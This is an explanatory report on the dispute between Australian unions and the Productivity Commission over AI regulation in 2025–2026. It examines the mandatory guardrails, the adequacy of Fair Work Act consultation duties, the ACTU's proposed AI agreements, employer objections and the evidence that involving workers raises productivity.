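# Australian Unions' Response to the Productivity Commission's Advice on AI Regulation

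## What did the Productivity Commission advise, and who objected?

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Australian Government's independent research and advisory body on economic, social and environmental policy, advised the government to rely on existing law to address harms from AI and to pause its plan for mandatory "guardrails" on high-risk AI. The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national peak body of Australian unions, rejected that advice and wanted an AI Act, a regulator, and enforceable agreements between employers and their staff. The dispute continued at a government economic summit later that month. By December 2025 the government had moved away from the guardrails. Its National AI Plan relies first on existing law, a change the Commission welcomed. In September 2026 the ACTU was still calling for a regulator.

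The Productivity Commission advises but does not make law. In December 2024 the Treasurer, Jim Chalmers, asked it to hold five inquiries into ways of raising productivity, which had grown more slowly in the decade to 2020 than in any decade for 60 years. The inquiries covered economic dynamism, workforce skills, data and digital technology, care services, and clean energy. Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson ran the data and digital technology inquiry, which included AI, and set out their draft advice in the interim version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025).

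Sally McManus was ACTU secretary at the time, and assistant secretary Joseph Mitchell made most of the organisation's public statements on AI. McManus has since left, but her successor, Donnelly, has kept up the campaign, arguing in *AI tech pioneers' fears of AI beyond human control* (2026) that an effective regulator was overdue.

### The 2024 guardrails

The plan the Commission wanted to pause dated from September 2024. The ADM+S Centre's *Australian Government proposes 'Mandatory Guardrails' for High-Risk AI* quotes Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, as saying people wanted "protections in place if things go off the rails". Under the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI would have had ten legal duties. They would have had to publish an accountability process, manage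 risks, protect and govern their data, test their systems, keep a human able to intervene, tell people when AI is involved in a decision, give those people a way to challenge it, share information along the supply chain, keep records, and certify that they had complied. The department called the existing regulatory system "not fit for purpose" for AI's distinct risks. It did not choose between amending existing laws sector by sector, passing a framework law, and passing an economy-wide AI Act.

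Whether a use counted as high-risk would depend on how badly it might affect people's rights, health, safety or legal position, or society at large. Several of the department's examples came from the workplace. Using software to decide whether a job applicant is suitable would qualify. Automated rosters that don't account for an employee's caring duties might also qualify, as might systems that monitor workers to judge their performance. Pre-filling a payroll form probably would not. The department also suggested, but did not propose requiring, that organisations consider including workers when they assess the effects of workplace AI.

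Consultation closed on 4 October 2024, and within a fortnight the government had published 275 submissions, according to *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024). The plan then stalled. Ten months later, *Harnessing AI and data through a new regulatory blueprint*, by the lawyers Rountree, Lu and colleagues (2025), noted that the government had still not indicated what it would decide.

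### The advice

The Commission's interim report of 5 August 2025 made three draft recommendations on AI. One was that the government should complete its "gap analyses", which are reviews of whether existing law covers the harms AI can cause in a given area and what would need to change if it does not, and immediately start any it had not begun. The regulator with expertise in each area would examine how people use AI there, how much risk it adds, and whether current rules already deal with that risk, perhaps with better guidance or enforcement. The Commission offered as a template a review by the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices and had found its own framework robust, though some definitions needed adjusting. The Commission listed four publicly announced federal reviews, on health care, therapeutic goods, consumer law and copyright, but none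 on employment law.

The Commission said the government should write AI-specific laws only as a last resort, when it can neither adapt an existing framework nor write a technology-neutral law, which regulates a harm such as discrimination whatever tool causes it. It also advised the government to pause the mandatory guardrails until the reviews were complete, and then to apply them only to harms that other laws could not address. The Commission called for urgency but set no deadline, so the pause had no fixed end.

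The Commission based this advice on the claim that few of AI's risks are wholly new. Fake images and the manipulation of public opinion existed before AI, which made them easier to produce and more common. The Commission therefore argued that regulators should target the additional risk and leave the rest to existing law. It applied the same reasoning to work. Unions had complained to a Senate inquiry that employers were bringing in AI without consulting staff. The Commission replied that the Fair Work Act already puts a consultation term into every enterprise agreement (an enforceable agreement on pay and conditions between an employer and its employees). It added that every modern award, which sets minimum conditions for an industry or occupation, has one too. The ACTU considers those terms inadequate for AI.

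The Productivity Commission also argued that if a harm predates AI, the law should target the harm rather than the technology. It made this case most fully in December, in the final version of *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). A ban on discriminating against job applicants applies whether or not an employer uses AI, and it will still apply when a later technology replaces AI. A rule about AI alone doesn't cover the same harm done by other means, and it discourages firms from adopting AI even where the old way of working does the same damage.

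The Commission conceded that this does not always work. Australia has specific rules for cars, for example, and a model must meet national design rules before anyone can import it. The department had made similar comparisons in 2024 to gene technology, nuclear technology and medicines. So both sides accepted that some technologies should have their own rules. They disagreed about whether AI is one of them, and about what the government should do while it finds out.

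The Commission also expected guardrails to make business less certain, not more as the department had promised, because new economy-wide rules would overlap with existing ones and courts might have to work out what they meant. It argued that even the threat of such rules can make firms delay investment. The Australian Information Industry Association, a technology lobby, told the inquiry of a "wait-and-see" effect. The Commission cited studies of Europe's General Data Protection Regulation which found that technology venture investment in the EU fell by 24% relative to the United States and the entry of new apps into the global market fell by half.

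This is the weakest part of the case. Data protection law is only an analogy, and on AI itself the Commission admitted that it was difficult to know how far such worries had reduced investment. Not all the firms it quoted wanted less law. MYOB, an accounting software company, wanted to know what the guardrails would require, when, and of whom. Passing the guardrails into law would answer those questions about as well as dropping them. Montu, a healthcare company, feared overreach but added that an absence of clear regulation "creates risks of its own".

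The Commission also wanted Australia to follow international practice, since the country imports much of its AI. In August the Commission described AI-specific law as rare, but the count in its final report showed a more even split. Jurisdictions with broad AI laws produced about 35% of the economic output of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Those with narrow laws produced about 16%, and those that had passed no AI laws produced about 49%. The Commission read this as a lack of consensus.

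### Three objections to the guardrails

The Commission thought the ten guardrails were sensible as voluntary guidance, especially for small businesses with no risk procedures of their own, but it opposed making them compulsory.

The Commission's main complaint was that the proposal ignored existing law. The duties would apply to every high-risk use, even those that current rules or a new technology-neutral law could control. A company selling an AI-based medical device, for example, would have to prove the same things twice with no gain in safety, because the Therapeutic Goods Administration had found close parallels to all ten guardrails in its existing rules. The complaint was slightly overstated, since one of the department's three options was to write the duties into existing sector laws. Rountree and colleagues observed that this option lines up with the Commission's own preference.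 But the department had also said that the guardrails would not replace any existing obligation, so the double burden was a real prospect. It is less clear how common it would be, because medical devices already go through safety checks before sale, which makes them a favourable example for the Commission.

The proposal also covered general-purpose models, which have many uses. The Commission warned that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok could all count as high-risk by default, depending on a capability threshold that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources had not specified. The department had in fact gone further and proposed to cover all general-purpose models, while asking for views on a threshold. It reasoned that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, and that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

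In the final report the Commission added that the guardrails regulated processes rather than outcomes. A firm can test its system, write a risk plan and disclose what it has done, and the system may still harm someone. Some submitters answered that process duties make the existing law enforceable. The department had argued similarly in 2024 that its approach would let consumers, workers and citizens make meaningful use of rights they already have. A job applicant rejected by software has a right not to suffer discrimination, but will struggle to use it if the employer kept no record of how the software ranked people. The Commission replied that not all laws depend on process duties to be enforceable, and that only a gap analysis can show which ones do.

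### The productivity estimate

The Commission advised caution in regulating AI because it expected large economic gains from the technology. It thought AI would likely raise multifactor productivity, which is output per combined unit of labour and capital, by more than 2.3% over a decade. Estimates in other studies ranged from 0.5% to 13%.

The 2.3% figure is a revision of the lowest of those estimates, which came from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Both calculations multiply the share of economic activity that AI affects by the average gain in that activity.

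| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 20% |
| Exposed tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of activity affected | 4.6% | 14% |
| Productivity gain in that activity | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Total gain over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the second row. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of whether single firms could profitably automate visual tasks at 2022 computing prices. The Commission assumed prices would keep falling and half of all adoption would use ready-made products that many firms share. It put the profitable share at 50% for custom systems and 90% for ready-made ones, and took the average. It also assumed that in half of cases AI saves capital as well as labour. For example, if eight programmers can do the work of ten, the firm needs fewer laptops and less office space.

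Dividing 2.3% by labour's 53% share of national income gives the Commission's figure of about 4.3% for labour productivity. With GDP at roughly A$2.67 trillion, that is A$116 billion. This is best read as how much larger annual output would be at the end of the decade, not as a total earned over ten years. A 0.5% gain, the bottom of the range, would be worth about A$26 billion.

The Commission called the uncertainty considerable. The gains may be larger than estimated, because most of the evidence on individual tasks came from older AI models, or smaller if uptake is slow, competition is weak or workers move into less productive industries. More fundamentally, the A$116 billion is of limited use in the argument about regulation because it is an estimate of what AI might add to the economy, not of what the guardrails would cost. The Commission gave no figure for that cost.

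### Who objected, and when

The interim report drew more than 700 submissions across all its topics. On AI regulation, business groups generally favoured waiting for the gap analyses, while many other participants said that AI was moving too fast for the country to do without dedicated legislation. Copyright owners had a separate grievance, over a possible exception that would let developers train AI on their work without permission. The ACTU was among the objectors, but it had published its own programme for AI before it saw the Commission's draft:

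- **5 September 2024:** The government opens consultation on the mandatory guardrails.
- **13 December 2024:** The Commission receives the Treasurer's request for five inquiries.
- **29 July 2025:** The ACTU publishes its demands in the ACTU's *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*. iTnews, in *Union calls for 'mandatory' employee consultations on AI programs*, links them to the coming Economic Reform Roundtable, a meeting of government, business, unions and experts.
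- **5 August 2025:** The Commission releases its interim report.
- **19–21 August 2025:** The roundtable meets in Canberra, where, as Treasury (2025) later recounted, the ACTU argues that workers must be partners in deciding how employers use AI.
- **15 September 2025:** Submissions on the interim report fall due.
- **19 December 2025:** The Commission's final report, dated 10 December, becomes public.

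## Why did unions say existing law was not enough?

The ACTU replied to the interim report within a day, in a press release of 6 August titled *PC Report proposes to sell out Australian workers and their industries* (2025). It complained about regulation, training, pay and where productivity comes from, but did not name any statute or clause that fails to cover AI. Unions argued elsewhere that existing law falls short in this way, mostly in relation to the duty to consult staff.

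### The complaints of 6 August

The ACTU said the Productivity Commission had taken the technology companies' side and left Australians without economy-wide protection against the misuse of AI. Joseph Mitchell accused the Commission of asserting that any economy-wide rules would hinder productivity. This overstates the Commission's position, because its draft advice kept such rules as a last resort. But the advice set no deadline for the gap analyses, so the ACTU had some reason to treat the delay as a refusal.

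The national secretary of the Community and Public Sector Union (CPSU) cited robodebt as an example of what misuse can do, in The Canberra Times' *Public Service Union Calls for AI Regulation and Job Protection* (2025). Robodebt was a government scheme that used automated calculations to claim welfare debts that many people did not owe. Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025), of the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, write in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years but ended up paying A$2.4 billion to those affected. They also note that robodebt was not AI, just a fairly crude algorithm. The example therefore supports the Productivity Commission's case about as much as the union's, because a law confined to AI would not have covered robodebt, while a technology-neutral law on automated decisions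 could have.

Davis and colleagues' better objection was that the Productivity Commission put a figure on AI's benefits but not on its harms. They suggested that AI-related scams alone might cost Australians around A$500 million a year. That estimate is rough because it attributes to AI all of the increase in scam losses in early 2025, which was about a quarter. They also cited an audit that found the Australian Taxation Office had not completed data ethics assessments for 74% of the 43 AI models it had in use. The missing assessments matter because the Productivity Commission was content to leave the guardrails voluntary.

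The ACTU's complaint that the report had no plan for skills is a fair criticism of the report but less fair to the Productivity Commission, which was running a separate inquiry into workforce skills and gave that overlap as one reason for concentrating on regulation. On job losses, the final report said only that the government might need to consider specific retraining support if AI displaced many workers. The United Workers Union, whose 150,000 members include warehouse, cleaning and care workers, answered both inquiries in its *Productivity Commission 5 Pillars Inquiry* (2025). The union wanted employers to pay staff for training time and cover their shifts, and it doubted that financial incentives for employers would achieve much.

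The Productivity Commission had a weaker answer to the question of who gets the gains. The Treasurer's terms of reference treat productivity growth as the main driver of real wages. The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), the union for journalists and performers, disputed this in its *Submission to the Productivity Commission Interim Report* (2025), calling the link "increasingly tenuous". The United Workers Union also raised a problem with how productivity is measured. Aged care homes must now provide an average of 215 minutes of direct care per resident per day, which improves care but doesn't show up as higher productivity.

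A gap analysis would not address any of this, because no regulator has the job of preventing an unequal division of the gains from AI. To that extent, the unions and the Productivity Commission were arguing about different things.

Mitchell's last argument did address the Productivity Commission's main concern, productivity. "AI itself will not deliver productivity growth," he said; skilled people would, if employers trained, supported and fairly paid them. If he is right, the gains from a duty to involve workers may cover its cost, and it is a mistake to count the duty only as a cost of regulation. The ACTU said academic research supported this but did not name any.

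Business groups defended the advice. O'Neill (2025), in *'Tech bros get all the benefits'*, reported that Innes Willox, chief executive of the employers' association Ai Group, said governments should regulate behaviour and "not technology". Misrepresenting a product is illegal, he said, whether the seller uses a fax machine or an AI tool. Bran Black of the Business Council of Australia called the advice a "sensible middle ground" and said the ACTU would cut Australia off from technological change. Willox's argument is strong for fraud and discrimination, where the law forbids an outcome, but weaker for consultation, where the law prescribes a procedure and the dispute is over whether that procedure starts early enough.

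### What employers already have to do

Section 205 of the Fair Work Act 2009 requires enterprise agreements to include the consultation terms that the Productivity Commission relied on. These terms must oblige the employer to consult employees about "a major workplace change that is likely to have a significant effect" on them, and must allow employees a representative. If an agreement has no such term, a model term applies automatically. The ACTU's *Model Terms for Enterprise Agreements & Copied State Instruments* (2024) notes that employers and unions very often negotiate something different from the model.

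Ministers set the model term by regulation until February 2025, when the Fair Work Commission took over. This is the national workplace tribunal, which is separate from the Productivity Commission. The tribunal heard from unions and employers, then explained its choices in *Model terms for enterprise agreements and copied State instruments* (2025). Its rules on major change still broadly follow test cases from 1984.

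Under the model term, the duty arises when three things are true:

- The employer "has made a definite decision" to introduce a change.
- It is a major change to production, program, organisation, structure or technology.
- It is likely to have a significant effect on employees.

The employer must then consult staff "as soon as practicable". It must discuss the change, its likely effects and ways to reduce any harm, and give staff the relevant information in writing, including its reasons. It must also genuinely consider what they say and take reasonable steps to tell them the outcome. The Fair Work Commission strengthened these rules somewhat in 2025, shortly before the Productivity Commission cited them, by adding the duties to give reasons and report the outcome.

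Workers can't block a change their employer wants to make. In a 2010 case that the tribunal quoted, a federal judge called the right to be consulted valuable but "not a right of veto". The ACTU had asked for a clause to stop employers from introducing a change until they had consulted staff and given them a genuine chance to influence it. The tribunal included such a clause in its draft but removed it because several parties thought the wording uncertain.

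The term also lets employers withhold confidential or commercially sensitive information. This exception predates AI but may matter more with it. An employer that buys software to score or schedule its staff could say the vendor's method is secret, and staff would then have to comment on the software without knowing how it scores or schedules them.

Modern awards have similar clauses. *Consultation requirements for national system employers*, a guide from Western Australia's chamber of commerce (CCIWA), describes separate duties for large redundancies. An employer making 15 or more people redundant must consult the unions entitled to represent them about how to avoid or reduce the dismissals.

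### Is consultation after the decision too late?

According to the Productivity Commission's final report, the ACTU and the United Workers Union said that section 205 is insufficient for AI. Their best argument concerns the words "definite decision". By the time a company has definitely decided to introduce an AI system, it has often chosen a supplier and worked out which jobs will change. Staff can still suggest ways to soften the effects but are unlikely to change the plan.

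The ACTU and other unions therefore asked the tribunal to start the duty when an employer *proposes* a major change. The tribunal saw "much to be said" for the view that genuine consultation must generally come before the decision, and it quoted the 2010 judgment at length. The judge had written that consultation means saying "I'm thinking of doing this; what have you got to say about that?" rather than telling someone "this is what is going to be done".

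Employers opposed the change with what the tribunal called "concern (or even alarm)". The Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (ACCI) and the Business Council both took part in the case, and the Productivity Commission names both as saying that section 205 is adequate for AI. Employers argued that nobody would know when a proposal was firm enough to trigger the duty, and that consulting so early would hamper the development of ideas. They also said that the change could conflict with listed companies' disclosure obligations, and that there was not enough evidence to abandon a decades-old rule.

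The worry about uncertainty is reasonable, particularly for AI. A firm may try a dozen tools and keep one, and a duty to consult over every trial would be a nuisance to everyone. But under the same model term, an employer that "proposes" to change regular rosters or ordinary hours must already consult before it decides. Employers can evidently tell when they are proposing a new roster, though a roster is simpler than a technology strategy.

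The tribunal kept "definite decision" for the time being and said it would hold further proceedings later in 2025. It was short of time, with new terms due by 26 February, and it was also worried about existing agreements. Section 205 doesn't mention a definite decision, and if the Act, properly read, requires consultation before the decision, many agreements may not comply. In that case the unions would need only a tribunal ruling on the present law on this point, not a new law. Such a ruling would mean that the existing framework had needed repair, but it would also fit the Productivity Commission's preference for repairing existing frameworks.

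### Which effects count

Some changes may not trigger the duty to consult at all. The model term lists the effects that count as significant: dismissals, changes to the size or make-up of the workforce or the skills it needs, fewer job or promotion opportunities, less job security, altered hours, retraining or transfer, and job restructuring. A voice bot that replaces call-centre staff is clearly covered. The list doesn't mention monitoring or the pace of work, which are among the things unions complain about most.

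The ACTU asked the tribunal to make the list open-ended, so that other significant effects would count. The tribunal refused, saying that an open list would make the clause uncertain and that the similar list in modern awards is probably closed too. It said that an agreement with too narrow a definition might breach section 205, but that no party had shown that the current list left out an effect that should count.

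The United Workers Union described what looks like such an effect. In early 2024 the supermarket chain Woolworths introduced a performance programme for warehouse staff, in which software estimated how long each order should take and managers could discipline people who fell short of 100%. One worker with more than 30 years in the industry was given 40 minutes for an order that he thought could take 70. Members told the union that they had to break safety rules to keep up, and that nobody had consulted them about the new standards. Their complaint was mainly about speed, which is not on the list, though a lawyer could argue that a target backed by discipline reduces job security, which the list does include.

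The union's members went on strike for 17 days in November and December 2024 and won, among other things, a clause protecting them from discipline over how fast they work. An employer group could fairly call that a success for existing law, since enterprise bargaining produced an enforceable limit on an automated system. The union replied that people shouldn't have to give up 17 days' wages to get such a limit. Workers without a strong union could not have got it. However, the case is not clearly about AI. The union calls the software algorithmic, but a manager with a stopwatch could have set the same targets, which again favours a rule about work pace over one about AI.

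The union's home care example concerns a worker it calls Anna, who has more than 20 years' experience. She said her employer had replaced local staff who drew up rosters two weeks ahead with software that looks for the cheapest route between clients. When a client cancels, the software recalculates, and her whole day can change overnight. Some clients see five different workers in a week. If Anna's employer moved from fortnightly rosters to daily ones, it arguably had to consult first under the rule on rosters. If it didn't consult, an existing rule went unenforced. This is one worker's account, without the employer's side, but it suggests that some of what unions attribute to gaps in the law may be poor compliance, which better enforcement could address without an AI Act.

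Enforcement can take years. The law firm Lander & Rogers describes a dispute over the hospital operator Healthscope's closure of a laundry, in which one of the main issues was whether the closure was a "major change". Almost all the affected employees had lost their jobs by about 10 December 2017, but the court didn't hear the case until May 2020.

### The Productivity Commission's answer

The final report did not settle whether the present consultation terms are adequate for AI. Its short box on the subject noted an "ongoing debate" and cited unions on one side and employers on the other. It did not discuss the words "definite decision" or the tribunal's doubts about them, although the tribunal had published those doubts ten months earlier.

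Many participants feared that people would be harmed while the government waited for the gap analyses. The Productivity Commission replied that fixing and enforcing existing law was itself an urgent way to protect people.

Davis and colleagues proposed working on the reviews and the guardrails at the same time. They wanted a quick, high-level review of the areas where AI poses the greatest risk, and thought it would be a mistake to search all of Australian law for deficiencies. Meanwhile, the government would develop the guardrails as a framework law, with default definitions and rules that other laws could depart from. They agreed with the Productivity Commission that technology-neutral law should be the normal choice, so they disagreed mainly about the order in which things should happen.

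The Productivity Commission rejected this. It said the reviews had to be finished first because guardrails designed earlier could not make clear how they fitted with other law. That is a good reason to delay finishing the guardrails but a weaker reason to delay starting them, since a quick review could have shaped the drafting as it went along. The argument for waiting also depends on the reviews being done.

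### Evidence from workplaces

The best-known test of existing law began in July 2025, when the Commonwealth Bank, one of Australia's largest banks, said it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI voice bot. The Finance Sector Union disputed the bank's claim that the bot had reduced the workload, and took the matter to the Fair Work Commission. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, accepting that the jobs were not redundant.

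Existing law worked in that a union used an ordinary dispute process and, within weeks, 45 people could keep their jobs. But the bank had announced the cuts before anyone outside management could test its figures, which is the weakness unions see in the "definite decision" rule. The bank also backed down without a ruling, so the case set no precedent. Most importantly, the bank was wrong about its workload. If the bot had done what the bank expected, the union could have insisted on consultation but could not have vetoed the cuts. The case is good evidence that consultation catches mistakes and that employers would benefit from catching them earlier, but it offers little evidence about what would happen to workers whom AI really can replace.

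*Women at more risk of AI disruption at work* (Page, 2026) reports an Australian Services Union survey suggesting that consultation about AI is uncommon in the industries the union covers. AI use at work rose from 73% in 2025 to 78.5% in 2026, but only 33.2% of workers reported consultation about it and 32.5% of workplaces offered any training. The union had already told a parliamentary committee in October that the rollout was "uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric" (McNamara, 2026, *Worker union criticises 'uncoordinated, employer and developer-centric' AI rollout*).

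The published results don't include the sample size or how the union chose its respondents, so they can't be generalised to all Australian workers. They also don't show that two-thirds of employers broke the law. Someone who uses a chatbot to tidy up emails counts as using AI at work, but no consultation clause would apply. The survey shows that a lot of AI enters workplaces without consultation, but not how often employers had a duty to consult. The CPSU's 2024 survey of almost 2,000 public servants found a similar lack of training. More than 40% knew of AI being used in their workplace, and almost none had received training in it.

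The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has been working on a review that could sort out which of these problems come from the law and which from employers ignoring it. The department describes the review's scope in *AI and the Digital Transformation of Workplaces* (2026), part of a set of heavily redacted briefings it released under freedom of information law. The review examines whether the Fair Work Act and work health and safety law remain "fit for purpose" as AI spreads. Its list of issues includes consultation, surveillance and work intensification, so it should deal with both the "definite decision" rule and cases like the Woolworths warehouses.

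In February 2026 the department was consulting other agencies on the analysis. In April it planned to discuss the analysis with unions and employers and then publish it, though it had earlier advised that the government would decide whether to publish it. In May it was still working on the analysis, and the briefings contain no conclusions. Nine months after the Productivity Commission had called for such reviews to begin immediately, unions and employers had no official finding on whether workplace law was adequate for AI.

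## What did unions want instead?

The ACTU proposed new rules for AI at work before there was an official finding on whether workplace law was adequate for it. On 29 July 2025, a week before the Productivity Commission released its interim report, it proposed requiring employers to reach an "AI Implementation Agreement" with their workforce before introducing new AI. A national AI Act and a new regulator, the National AI Authority, would back the agreements.

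Each agreement would include guarantees about job security, training and retraining, openness about how the employer uses the technology, privacy, and the collection and use of workers' data. Employers without an agreement would lose government funding. The ACTU's Joseph Mitchell gave government contracts and research and development incentives as examples of this funding.

Requiring employers to reach an agreement with staff goes well beyond requiring them to consult earlier. Under current consultation terms, an employer must listen to its staff but may then go ahead regardless. If it had to reach an agreement, it would need their consent to the terms. The ACTU blurred this difference in its announcement by describing the agreements both as a way to make employers consult and as something employers would have to reach. Much of the later argument about a union "veto" comes from that ambiguity.

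### A call centre under the proposal

Suppose a company with a 200-person call centre wants an automated phone agent to handle routine calls and expects to need 40 fewer staff. The ACTU listed the subjects an agreement must cover but gave no timetable or wording, so the dates and promises in this example are invented.

1. In March, managers find a product they like. Before committing to it, they tell staff and any union what it does, which calls it would take and how many jobs it would affect.
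2. In April and May, the two sides negotiate. The company might agree to let numbers fall as people leave instead of forcing anyone out, to pay for training in harder calls, to tell staff whether the software rates their work, and not to use call recordings to discipline them.
3. In June, both sides sign and the company switches on the phone agent.
4. In September, if the company announces forced redundancies after all, staff can ask a regulator or tribunal to enforce the agreement.

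Under present law, the company could choose the product and decide on 40 job cuts in March, consult in April, and launch in May despite everyone's objections, as long as it had genuinely considered them. It would not have to make any of the promises in step 2. If the phone agent only took overflow calls and nobody lost a job, the company might not have to consult at all. The ACTU's proposal, by contrast, mentions no minimum level of impact for consultation.

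*The Impact of AI on the Workplace*, a study for the OECD by Milanez (2023), describes a similar case at a British firm. The firm's partnership agreement with its union promised early talks about new technology and included commitments on job security. The firm then introduced a chatbot that answers customers or passes them to staff. Nobody lost their job, but the firm stopped hiring customer service staff and the workforce shrank as people left. Such an agreement can protect current employees even as the number of jobs falls.

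### What the ACTU left undefined

The ACTU did not define AI. Its 2024 submission on the government's guardrails had described any AI system that affects people's work in any manner as inherently high-risk. With a definition that broad, a firm might need an agreement before staff could use a writing assistant that a software company had added to their email. It is also unclear whether an upgrade to an existing system would count as a new introduction.

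The biggest gap is what happens when the two sides cannot agree. The call-centre company might have to abandon its phone agent, which would give its staff a veto. A tribunal might instead settle the terms, in which case staff would have no veto but the launch might be months late. Or the company might be free to go ahead and lose only its public funding. The funding penalty suggests that the ACTU expected some employers to use AI without an agreement.

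The ACTU's earlier policy document, *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), leans towards having a tribunal settle disputes over AI at work, with a "clear and unequivocal" power to arbitrate them. The ACTU also accepted that some job losses were unavoidable, and in those cases asked for compensation, retraining and help finding other work. The guarantee of job security in an agreement therefore need not mean a ban on redundancies.

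The proposal also did not explain how small or non-unionised firms would comply. A dental practice with six staff may have no union member to negotiate with. The staff could perhaps vote on a standard agreement written by the new authority, but the ACTU did not suggest this or say whether small firms would be exempt. The funding penalty would hardly matter to the dental practice, but it could ruin a start-up that depends on research incentives.

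Nobody can estimate what the scheme would cost or say how many employers it would cover until someone supplies more detail. A short press release before a summit can reasonably leave that detail for later.

### How the demands changed

Much of the July proposal was already a year old. The 2024 policy had called for a national AI authority, binding rules instead of voluntary codes, and consultation before employers make their final decisions. The compulsory AI agreements and the funding penalty were new.

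In February 2025 a House of Representatives committee recommended stronger duties to consult workers before, during and after the introduction of new technology. The ACTU's *New report on AI recommends stronger rights and protections for workers* (2025) welcomed this, along with proposals to limit surveillance and ban the sale of workers' personal data. Mitchell said there should be "no decision about us without us". The committee had recommended only consultation, but five months later the ACTU was asking for agreements.

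In June, Marin-Guzman (2025) reported a more radical demand in the Australian Financial Review article *ACTU Advocates for Workers' Right to Refuse AI Use*. Unions wanted workers to be able to refuse to use AI when it was not in the public interest. One paragraph of the policy itself is narrower, giving workers in "some fields" a right to reject AI completely where it would be inappropriate or too risky, such as in medical decision-making. The next paragraph is wider, calling for the removal of any barriers to workers deciding how they will work with technology, including AI. A nurse could rely on the first paragraph to reject software that chooses treatments, and the second could support a call-centre worker who simply doesn't want an AI phone agent. The July proposal did not mention a right to refuse.

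Unions kept campaigning after the roundtable. The ACTU's *Unions seizing the opportunities of AI and protecting the fair go* (2025) reported on a symposium at Parliament House in September, where nurses, actors, bank staff and ride-share drivers described how AI was changing their work. In April 2026, ABC News (2026) covered a study backed by the SDA, the main union for retail and fast-food workers. The study urged the government to set up an AI task force and review the Fair Work Act.

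By September 2026 the ACTU also wanted a licensing regime for AI models. Its new secretary, Melissa Donnelly, called for one after the heads of several AI companies had warned that the technology was advancing too quickly. Developers would have to be open about the products they sell in Australia, submit to regular safety audits and report major incidents. Those that broke the rules would face heavy penalties, and the regulator could ultimately ban an unsafe model. Donnelly wanted the regulator to be a stronger version of the AI Safety Institute, which the government had created earlier that year.

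Licensing deals with dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of human control, which an agreement between one employer and its staff could do little about. But it is no substitute for such an agreement, because even if a developer had a licence to sell the phone agent in Australia, the call-centre staff would still have no say over the 40 job cuts.

The Australian Services Union concentrated on the workplace in its submission to the federal parliament's joint select committee on AI. McNamara reported in October 2026 that the union wanted a "worker-first approach" and more openness about the changes employers expect AI to bring. Of the members it surveyed, 51.3% expected AI to change their role significantly within three years, up from 39.9% in 2025. Almost half listed being replaced among their top three concerns. These figures measure members' expectations, not actual changes to their jobs,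 but they help explain why the union wants earlier information.

### Does involving workers raise productivity?

Two substantial studies support a weaker version of Mitchell's claim that AI's productivity gains come when workers are involved and protected.

Two weeks after the ACTU's proposal, Jobs and Skills Australia, the government agency that advises on workforce needs, published *Our Gen AI Transition* (2025), a study of generative AI. The agency consulted more than 150 people and organisations and drew on focus groups, interviews, case studies and economic modelling. It concluded that more input from workers "could improve the effectiveness of the technology", because experienced staff know how the work is done.

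Its main example is the University of Sydney, which let teaching staff design their own AI assistants instead of imposing a system on them. More than 60 educational institutions now use the resulting platform. This is good evidence that staff can design tools other people want, but it doesn't measure productivity, because the agency did not compare the university with one that had left its staff out. The agency also put AI regulation outside the scope of the study, so its findings cannot settle whether the law should require agreements.

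Milanez studied workplaces that had introduced AI. Research teams in eight countries conducted 325 interviews at 90 firms in 2021 and 2022, mostly in finance and manufacturing, and produced 96 case studies. Interviewees often said that consultation had helped a project succeed. In one case, claims staff at a Japanese car insurer doubted that an AI tool could estimate repair costs accurately or save them time. Managers surveyed them, made the tool more precise and easier to use, and won their agreement.

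This evidence is limited in several ways. About 60% of the interviews were with managers, human resources staff or the people leading AI projects, and only 26% were with workers or their representatives. Firms suggested which projects to study and may have picked the ones that went well. Firms that consult may also be better run in general. Most of the consultation was voluntary, so it provides little evidence of what happens when the law forces an unwilling employer to negotiate.

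A few cases involved stronger rights. At a German energy company, new software needs approval from a committee made up mostly of members of the works council, which represents staff. The committee approved an AI sales tool after hearing that managers could not use it to monitor individuals, but required the company to report back if the tool later affected jobs. A Canadian union won a clause requiring the employer to give 90 days' notice of new technology and details of its effects. If the employer fails to provide them, it cannot introduce the technology and must reinstate anyone it has displaced.

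These cases show that firms can introduce AI even when workers have real power over it, but that power may still have drawbacks. At an Austrian bank, the works council would approve a staff chatbot only if it answered general questions and not personal ones, to protect employees' privacy. The developer thought this made the product less capable. More importantly, Milanez studied firms that had already introduced AI, so the sample would not include projects that a works council had stopped.

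The OECD's *AI and work* describes surveys in which consultation and training were associated with better outcomes for workers. This favours the unions, but it is a correlation and concerns workers' experience rather than output. The Australian Government (2026), replying to the House committee, cited both Jobs and Skills Australia and the OECD case studies in support of involving workers. Those sources do support it as good practice, but the case for making agreements compulsory has to rest mainly on fairness, because people should have some say in changes that could put them out of work. That argument is respectable and would hold even if agreements added nothing to productivity.

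### What employers objected to

Employers objected that the proposal would be costly and slow and would transfer power to unions. In the Australian Industry Group's *ACTU demand for union-led AI regulatory regime would stifle innovation, undermine productivity*, Innes Willox called it another layer of red tape. He especially criticised the funding penalty, which he said would use public money to prop up businesses that struck deals with unions. He accepted that involving workers would sometimes be beneficial, but said that in other cases it was neither feasible nor desirable.

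Willox did not estimate the cost. The objection is still plausible for small firms and minor tools, where negotiating an agreement might take longer than installing the software. It is weaker for the 200-person call centre, where a few weeks of talks would cost little compared with replacing 40 people with a system that turned out not to work.

The mining industry's lobby, the Minerals Council of Australia (MCA), made the most detailed argument about delay and vetoes. The MCA's *Proposals to use artificial intelligence as a pretext to expand union control* (2025) warned that a union could claim an employer had not consulted properly, take the dispute to the Fair Work Commission and hold up any plan it disliked. On this account the tribunal, not the union, would decide whether the business could proceed, so the argument is about delay rather than a union veto. But delay alone can end a project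 when AI products change every few months. Whether it would depends on how quickly the tribunal had to rule, and the ACTU proposed no time limit.

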